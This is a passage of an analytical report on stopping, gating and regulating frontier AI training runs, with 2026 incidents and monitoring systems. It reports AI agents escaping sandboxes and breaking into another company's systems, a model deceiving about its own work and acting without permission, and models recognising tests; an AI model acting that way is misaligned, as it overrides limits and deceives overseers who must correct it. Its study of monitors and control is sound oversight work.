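Rollback doesn't recover spent computing or lost time, undo outside actions, or change the architecture. It also can't remove a fault that is older than the oldest intact checkpoint.

Foreman and colleagues found such a fault in one of their runs. The loss looked reasonable, but scores on a set of science questions stayed at the level of random guessing for more than 17,000 steps. The code stored the main copy of the weights in a 16-bit format. Near the value 1.0, that format can't represent changes much smaller than 0.008, and the corrections at each step were only about 0.000016. The computer rounded every correction to zero, so all 25 sets of weights that started at 1.0 were still there in every checkpoint. Weights that started closer to zero trained normally because the format can represent smaller changes in that range, which explains why the loss still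 fell.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with SmolLM3, which it planned to train on 11 trillion tokens with 384 processors in about a month. Training speed collapsed within hours of the first launch because the shared storage system kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset. The team copied the data to each machine, but the program that fed it to the model still slowed the run. A replacement program fixed the speed but made the loss noisier, so the team reshuffled the data and launched again.

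For two days, everything looked normal. Then, at about one trillion tokens, the team noticed the low benchmark scores mentioned earlier. It had already tested the changes in architecture and data, so it suspected tensor parallelism, which splits a model across processors. SmolLM2, the older model in that comparison, had fitted on one processor and hadn't needed it. The tests before launch had used tensor parallelism, but their results had looked normal. The team now trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the split version consistently had a higher loss.

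The scores were low because the code gave every processor sharing a matrix the same random seed, so parts of the matrix that should have been independent started with related values. The team found and fixed this within a day of noticing the low scores, but the fault had been present since the first step and affected every checkpoint. If the team had continued, it would probably have got a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. Instead, it restarted from the beginning and lost about 9% of its planned tokens, or a little over two days of training.

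A team can sometimes keep what a model has learned even when a run fails. Early in Microsoft AI's RL work, small numerical differences between the training software and the software that generated answers sometimes accumulated until a run collapsed. The company collected answers from before the collapse, used them to fine-tune a model from an earlier stage of training, and continued RL from there. It used the same method to transfer learned behaviour to newer versions of the underlying model, so even changing the base model in RL doesn't have to mean losing all the earlier work.

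### Partial reversal in other fields

Chip companies have a form of rollback too. The factory builds the transistors first and adds layers of metal wiring on top. The company can ask the factory to set some wafers aside before the wiring stage. If the first finished chips have a fault, engineers may be able to fix it by changing the wiring to use spare gates, and the factory can complete the stored wafers with new metal masks. This metal-layer respin saves the cost of new transistor masks and many weeks in the factory. It can't fix a fault in the transistors, just as rollback can't fix a fault that is older than the checkpoint.

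A chipmaker may also have to repair or replace chips it shipped before a metal-layer respin. In 2011, Intel found that part of a chipset (the chips that connect a processor to other components) could fail over time. It corrected the design by changing a metal layer, but it had already shipped chips to computer makers. It estimated that repairing and replacing them would cost a total of $700 million.

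Drug developers can stop giving a drug but can't undo an injury it has already caused, so they limit how many people receive it at once. In the 2006 London trial, the volunteers received the antibody in quick succession. European regulators later advised developers to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. A launch team has even fewer choices after liftoff. When a Soyuz rocket failed about two minutes into a flight in 2018, its escape system saved both crew members, but the rocket was lost.

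A training team can also copy the state it wants to preserve, which isn't possible with a patient or a rocket in flight. After training SmolLM3 on about seven trillion tokens, Hugging Face took a checkpoint and trained copies of it on different data mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. Each test took less than half a percent of the compute planned for the full run and left the main model unchanged. A team can therefore test a doubtful mid-run change on a copy before making it, and a formal review can't replace that test.

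### Deciding whether to stop

At any point in a run, the team should compare what it can still gain with what it still has to spend. Let W be the expected value of the finished model, C the cost of finishing it, and S the value the company would keep if it stopped now, such as a useful checkpoint. C should include the value of any other work that the cluster would have to postpone. Continuing makes financial sense when

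W − C > S

Suppose a 90-day run costing $200 million has reached day 60. The company has spent $133 million and needs another $67 million to finish. If the finished model would be worth $80 million and a stopped run would leave something worth $5 million, the company should continue, because $80 million − $67 million is $13 million, which is more than $5 million. The project will lose money either way, but it will lose less if the company finishes the run. If new test results lower the model's expected value to $60 million, the company should stop. The $133 million shouldn't affect either decision, because the company can't get it back.

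The progress a run has already made matters when deciding whether to restart, because it reduces the training left to do. Hugging Face found its fault after one trillion tokens. It could train on another 10 trillion to finish a weak model or start again and train on 11 trillion for a better one, so restarting was clearly worthwhile. If it had found the fault after eight trillion tokens, finishing the weak model would have taken only three trillion more and might have made more sense.

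A temporary pause needs much less evidence than a permanent stop. In the example, a six-hour pause costs about $0.56 million. If ignoring a real fault would waste ten days of computing, or $22 million, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. Suppose instead that the only choice at day 60 is to continue or to abandon the run for good. A good run would be worth $300 million more than the cost of finishing it, and stopping a bad one would save $67 million. Stopping then makes sense only when the chance that the run is bad exceeds 82%. A team that demands such strong evidence before pausing will discover many faults too late.

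During pretraining, the team can keep training while it investigates a suspected fault, if a few spare machines are enough for the investigation. The company then loses the extra hours of training only if the fault turns out to be real. This doesn't apply to a model that can act outside the cluster.

Most of these decisions don't need a formal meeting. The table shows one possible division of authority for pretraining. The limits are examples.

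| What the team finds | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A machine has failed | Resume from the latest checkpoint | Software |
| The loss has spiked but recovered within 50 steps | Continue and test the next two checkpoints | Engineer on duty |
| Three attempts from one checkpoint have failed | Roll back further | Engineer on duty |
| The loss has left its tolerance band | Investigate on spare machines, or pause for up to 12 hours | Training lead |
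| Every checkpoint contains the fault | Compare the cost of restarting with the cost of finishing | Executive who committed the cluster |
| W − C has fallen below S | Stop, unless the executive gives written reasons to continue | Executive who committed the cluster |

### Runs that developers abandoned or finished with poor results

BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM model, abandoned an earlier design after preliminary models with 104 billion parameters diverged irreversibly. The researchers suspected the 16-bit number format they were using. They switched to a format that covers a wider range of values for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and completed that run in 2022.

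Companies disclose much less. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had dropped a model called Arrakis because it didn't run as efficiently as the company had hoped. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that at least two large runs for OpenAI's Orion project had fallen short of expectations. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had finished training Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, but had delayed its release because of poor internal results.

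The reports don't establish that OpenAI and Meta continued these runs for too long. A disappointing model can still be worth finishing if most of the money is already spent, or if the company can use it to train smaller ones. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how much computing remained when the bad results arrived, and what the managers then expected the model to be worth. A company can keep this information for itself by recording W, C and S, with its reasons for continuing, each time a run crosses a stopping threshold.

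## Moving from training to tool use and internal deployment

Rollback works well in pretraining because everything that changes is inside the company's own cluster. In an RL run with tools, the model runs programs and may exchange data with other computers. If it does harm there, engineers can restore its weights, but they can't recall a message someone has read, make exposed data secret again or undo a break-in. The owner of a system the model broke into has to replace passwords and look for changes, and can't be sure of finding them all.

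In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In September, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot during training.

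Internal deployment, in which employees use the model for their work, can also do harm that takes longer to notice. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models had written more than 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer. If a company later finds that a model was untrustworthy, it can withdraw the model at once, but the code remains until somebody checks it, and some of that code may train or monitor the next model. Transformer also describes scenarios in which a model distorts research by altering numbers or hiding inconvenient results, or an employee misuses a version without the usual restrictions.

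### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the path from training to release into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations can use it. The model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

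OpenAI relies on different protections as a model gains access to more systems. During training, it is less certain of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape containment. Employees need a model that can do more, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, they can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

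The review before internal deployment therefore needs new evidence. A model that never left its sandbox may have behaved well, or may have had no opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September. It also writes that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, and a board committee may examine decisions about the protections at each stage. This wording doesn't specify which decisions they must examine.

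OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

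卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the guidelines also require somebody from another team to write a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new security flaw or other discovery undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. A dissent report could have helped before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the officials who made the decision. But everyone who can veto an OpenAI run works for OpenAI, which wants the model.

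OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they don't specify what the company must show before employees start using the model. They do propose a new kind of stopping threshold, under which developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block the run if this happens too often.

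### The holds of 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models more than once in 2026. After the July incident, it paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also postponed its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs. The postponed run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures in August. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

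The hold on the largest run was the closest to a stage gate, because OpenAI wanted evidence before making a new commitment and used smaller runs to gather some of it. The two-week pause and the 11-day stop were more like the clinical holds that the FDA imposes when a trial has gone wrong. Both began after an incident, though they may have prevented another.

OpenAI assessed each task before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. A fixed restart date would have pressured them to resume before finishing that work.

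In late September, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission (Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to put it through further RL runs, so the decision was closer to Recycle than to Kill in Cooper's terms. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

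This shows that a release gate can stop a model even after the company has spent heavily on it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work is a poor product, so a spending gate might have stopped it too. It is harder to know whether the company would withhold a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

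A hold on one class of models may only slightly reduce a lab's total processor use. On 7 August, preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to require more secure environments for it. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors counted, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

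In the earlier example of a $200 million run lasting 90 days, a two-week hold would free $31 million of computing. If the company could put 85% of it to equally good use, it would waste less than $5 million, plus whatever it lost through the delay. But the replacement work may be less valuable, and one week at one company is weak evidence. The hold protects outsiders only if the replacement work is safer than the run.

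InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

### Widening access in small steps

First-in-human drug trials widen exposure gradually. They start with a low dose in a small group, and investigators review the group's results before raising the dose.

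Many cancer trials use a rule called 3+3. Investigators give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three avoid serious side effects. Otherwise it stops raising the dose. If each patient has a probability r of a serious side effect, the chance of moving up is

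(1−r)^3 + 3r(1−r)^2 × (1−r)^3

A dose that seriously harms half of patients passes about 17% of the time, and one that seriously harms a tenth passes about 91% of the time. Testing on small groups therefore tends to catch common harms and miss rarer ones, which developers have to look for in later, larger trials.

A company can widen a model's access in the same way. It can begin with simulated services, then let ten employees use the model on real work, and later extend it to the whole staff. If the model completes n sessions at one level without a serious violation, the true violation rate could still be about 3/n, by the rule used earlier for test episodes. At that rate, a next step with ten times as many sessions would produce about 30 violations, and one with twice as many would produce about six. Smaller steps reduce the damage, but they can't rule out a violation so serious that even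 one is too many.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in two respects. RL keeps changing the model, so results from an earlier checkpoint go out of date, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, but a patient's body doesn't react differently because doctors are testing a drug.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the unexpected result that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. Tests can therefore help a company choose the better of two models even when they misstate how often either one will misbehave. Ranking models correctly isn't enough for deciding whether to widen access, because that decision depends on how often the model will misbehave.

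### Who can end a run

A flight safety officer from outside the mission team can destroy a rocket in flight without asking the launch director. Before launch, analysts draw lines that the rocket's debris must not cross, and the officer can act if debris looks likely to cross one. The analysts also work out how soon the rocket could endanger people if tracking failed, and the officer has to act within that time. On some rockets, an onboard computer now applies these rules.

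US launch rules call for a flight termination system with a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive successful trials to demonstrate that by testing alone, so they also rely on duplicate parts and tests of each component. Even so, on the first flight of the complete Starship rocket, in April 2023, the vehicle did not break up until about 40 seconds after the destruct command.

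In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff ended the run manually only about two and a half hours later, amid confusion over whether it should stop. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security. A company therefore needs to rehearse its stopping rule as well as write it down.

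In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identity number, which the software running the model checks before the model produces more output. After a stop order, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the software refuses all requests if Control Room fails. Researchers write and change their own experiment code, so OpenAI put the stop in the shared software underneath, much as rocket engineers keep the destruct system separate from guidance. Jobs in which the model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case.

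In OpenAI's Control Room, an engineer can order a stop, and in serious cases an automatic monitor can do so without waiting for a person, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*. Clubic adds that no independent body has published a check of the system.

The 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to decide whether it was false. If 500 agents each act every 20 seconds, they take 90,000 actions in that hour and fewer than 900 in the 35 seconds that follow. Raising and reviewing alerts faster would therefore help much more than speeding up the switch.

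An alert within an hour might have come soon enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in in July. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the incident through its new monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. However, OpenAI ran that test already knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

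OpenAI used a monitor for a model that works on long tasks. The monitor can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. This is reasonable when the user's own files are at stake, but a user waiting for a result is poorly placed to judge a risk to other people.

A flight safety officer who reacts to a false alarm destroys a good rocket, whereas a training team that stops a run over one can usually resume from a checkpoint, losing some computing time. Whoever can stop an RL run should therefore act on weaker evidence than a flight safety officer needs, and shouldn't have to justify each false alarm to the people whose run it interrupted.

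### What company frameworks require before training continues

Company safety frameworks state in advance what a developer will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Later versions vary more in what they require during training.

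The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous capability. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. A separate document from May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

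Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, is built around published plans for better safeguards and reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Managers may still stop a run because of a problem found in a risk report, but they aren't obliged to.

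The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large internal deployments. Because deployment triggers the review, a long RL run with tools could take place before anyone has to make a safety case.

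OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter on this point than any of these frameworks because they call for a case before a frontier RL run continues, whatever the model's capability level. However, the company can revise them.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base these thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a company could forecast it with a scaling law. Lower perplexity is better, so if the threshold were 6.8, a model with a forecast loss of 1.901 would cross it, with a perplexity of about 6.7. The company would know before pretraining that it had to prepare stronger safeguards.

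OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at using tools without passing the perplexity limit, a weakness that matters most in RL.

### What a safety case adds to a checklist

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning, so a company could need one long before it has a product to release.

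A company can use a checklist to confirm that it has a sandbox, a monitor and an alignment test, but in a safety case it also has to explain why they are enough together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a break-in in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, that 1 attempt in 100 gets past the sandbox, and that the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those. If the failures are independent, 1 episode in 2 million ends in an undetected break-in, and a run of a million episodes has a 39% chance of at least one.

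But an attempt that can get past the sandbox may also be harder for the monitor to recognise. If the monitor misses half of these attempts, the rate rises to 1 in 200,000, and the company should expect five undetected break-ins during the run. The checklist would be the same either way, whereas a good safety case states the assumption that the failures are independent, so critics can challenge it.

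Aviation also has an example of a bad safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had missed the danger when they prepared the Nimrod's safety case in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that their work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible defence against this kind of assumption, provided its writer has enough time and access to find real faults.

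Weak evidence is a harder problem. Aircraft engineers can often support their failure rates with long records of similar parts, but a company training a new model has no such record to support the numbers in the example. OpenAI writes that it can't test a model in every possible situation and has to rely on substitutes. It adds that newer models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. So the evidence can become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

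This objection applies more strongly to the claim that a model won't attempt harm than to claims about containment and monitoring, for which engineers can gather much more evidence. They can attack a sandbox repeatedly and count how often it fails, though a model in training may become more capable than the models used in those attacks. They can also plant known violations and measure how many the monitor catches. A safety case for a sealed training environment can rest mostly on these tests, but a case for internal deployment has to depend more on the model's good behaviour.

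One way to test a claim about behaviour is to divide it into parts. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has begun assessing at OpenAI whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine whether training encouraged such subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence on one of these questions is poor, OpenAI can see which part of its safety case to strengthen or which kind of access to withhold.

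### Where tool use calls for new gates

A company needs a formal safety gate wherever a model gains access to something the company can't restore. The table shows one possible arrangement, in which the people named can block the step.

| Before the model gets | What the company can't undo | Evidence required | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in a sealed sandbox | Little, if the sandbox holds | Attackers using the strongest available model fail to get out; a practice stop works | Security lead |
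| A live outside service during training | Messages sent and systems entered | A safety case with a written dissent; the monitor catches planted violations | Any senior reviewer |
| Access to real work for ten employees | Data exposed and code already in use | Alignment tests; staff have reviewed the permissions for each tool | Safety lead |
| Access for the whole staff | The same, on a larger scale | Results from the small group; a review of the code the model wrote | Any senior reviewer |
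| Outside users, through the company's servers | Harm done before withdrawal | Tests of misuse; a practice withdrawal | Any senior reviewer |
| Published weights | The publication itself | Evidence that the model is acceptably safe even if users remove its safeguards | Any senior reviewer |

The gate before a model gets access to a live outside service is the easiest to overlook, because it falls in the middle of training, when the team has no product to review. Many companies could avoid needing this gate by giving the model simulated services instead. The gate before internal deployment is harder to avoid, because employees want a model that can work with their real files and messages.

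Approval should cover a particular checkpoint and a stated set of tools. If RL continues, the company should repeat the tests after a fixed amount of additional compute, or sooner if the model's score on a dangerous skill rises sharply. A new tool or broader permissions should require a new approval even if the weights haven't changed.

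## Who outside the company can refuse permission

Besides passing its own reviews, a drug developer or private launch company needs permission from a government agency that has no product to sell. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the EU requires an AI company to get permission before it starts a training run. Governments can still act later. In June, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two released models for almost three weeks.

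### Who decides in the other fields

The FDA can impose a clinical hold before or during a drug trial, but if it doesn't do so in its 30-day review, the developer can start the trial without explicit approval. After the trials, however, the developer needs explicit approval to sell the drug, and must show that the drug works and is acceptably safe.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the US, mainly to protect people who aren't on board. An applicant has to show that the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 per 10,000 launches, and usually has to carry insurance for damage to others. The agency doesn't judge whether the rocket will reach orbit. After an accident, it can keep the company from flying again. The investigation of the April 2023 Starship flight listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship next flew seven months later.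 An FAA licence is almost purely a safety gate. In one way, that makes it a better analogy for AI training than drug approval, because a government worried about break-ins or weapons doesn't need to decide whether a model is useful.

NASA's own officials approve its missions, with advice from outside experts who have no veto. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its engineering and safety staff a separate line of authority, so they can take a disagreement with a project manager as far as the head of the agency. Outsiders have more control over the money. If a large mission's development cost exceeds its baseline by more than 30%, its funding ends by law 18 months after NASA reports the overrun, unless Congress authorises the project to continue.

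Drug trials and commercial rocket launches need a regulator's permission, but a tape-out, when a finished chip design goes to the factory, does not. In this respect, a training run is closer to a tape-out. US export controls can stop a factory from making an advanced chip for certain foreign customers, but officials look at who will receive the chip, not whether the design works.

### The voluntary US review

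*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

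The 30-day review window limits the government's access but doesn't require the company to wait. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a company can release its model even if the federal testers haven't finished.

The agencies completed the detailed framework in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it, and it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and doesn't clearly define a national security risk. During the review, the developer would limit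 its employees' access to the model and log everyone who used it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more relevant to the product, but by then pretraining and most of the RL are over, so the review could not have prevented an agent from breaking out of its sandbox during training. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the review also does nothing about developers who have no reason to cooperate, such as the Chinese companies that publish advanced open models.

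The government soon showed that it could block a model through export controls. On 12 June, it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but argued that it had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

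Two weeks later, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side described the technical changes behind the decision, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that this "should not become the long-term default".

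In practice, the US government can keep a model from the public. A similar order could also disrupt training by shutting out engineers who are foreign nationals. But officials use this power without published criteria, so companies can't plan a run around it, and an order that arrives after release can't prevent harm during training.

### European and state law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. A developer that intends to offer such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount of compute, or of learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so its run would cross the threshold about halfway through.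 The developer would know this from its plan and would have to notify the Commission well before then, but it would not have to wait for a reply.

The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can't forbid a training run, and the Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

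California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but none of these states licenses training runs. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't apply to the example run. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also have to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

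State laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill that circulated in Congress in June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in the same week.

The table shows when each authority can act.

| Authority | Before or during a run | At release | After release | Can it forbid a run? |
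|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | A developer can ask whether its model is covered | Up to 30 days of access, if the developer agrees | No role | No |
| US export controls | Could shut out foreign engineers | Could limit who gets access | Cut off two models in June 2026 | Not directly |
| European Commission | Receives notice of large runs | Can enforce duties to test and reduce risks | Can restrict or recall a model | No |
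| California, and New York from 2027 | Receives reports on internal risks (California) | Requires a public report on the model | Receives incident reports and can seek fines | No |

The size of a fine affects how seriously a company takes these duties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, the cost of about 11 hours of the earlier $200 million run. If the fine were all that mattered, a company could profit by breaking the law to avoid a single day's delay. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for a company with a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, or six times the cost of the run.

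### What a regulator provides besides permission

An agency such as the FDA also sets a common standard of evidence, reads that evidence sceptically, remembers failures across the industry, and makes competitors wait under the same rules. AI companies now have several partial substitutes. The newest is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord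 on Thursday*, 2026).

The accord could eventually lead to a common standard. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their controls. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might check. Companies that write their own standard also have a reason to choose one they already meet. That could change if the White House makes the accord binding, which it was considering in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

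Embedded evaluators can provide the sceptical reading. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models and records, as Apollo Research has begun to do at OpenAI. They can examine a run in progress, which neither the US review nor a release report allows. An auditor often has a narrower task, such as checking that the company followed its own procedures, and a dangerous run could pass that check. Board members can stop a project, but few have the time or expertise to find a flaw in a safety case. All three depend on the company for information, and a critical evaluator or auditor may also lose the next contract.

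The FDA receives trial data on both failed and successful drugs, so its reviewers may recognise a danger they have already seen in another company's drug. AI companies have no equivalent shared record. Incident reports to California and the European Commission could start one, but they won't include most abandoned runs or near misses. An auditor who works for several companies will see more, though confidentiality agreements may stop them from warning one client about another's mistake.

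An equal delay for every company is the hardest to provide without a law. If every company must wait for approval, none loses its place by waiting, but under a voluntary review a company can skip the wait and launch first. An evaluator or a board can delay only the company it evaluates or oversees. The unpublished US framework may even favour the largest developers, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, because they have read the rules while most open-source developers were left out of the preview.

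### The debate over drug-style approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a combination of required testing and a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. Companies follow the testing rules because they need approval, and tests that follow those rules let the regulator make an informed decision. A drug company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust because it will need approval for future products, as would an AI company that plans a new model every few months.

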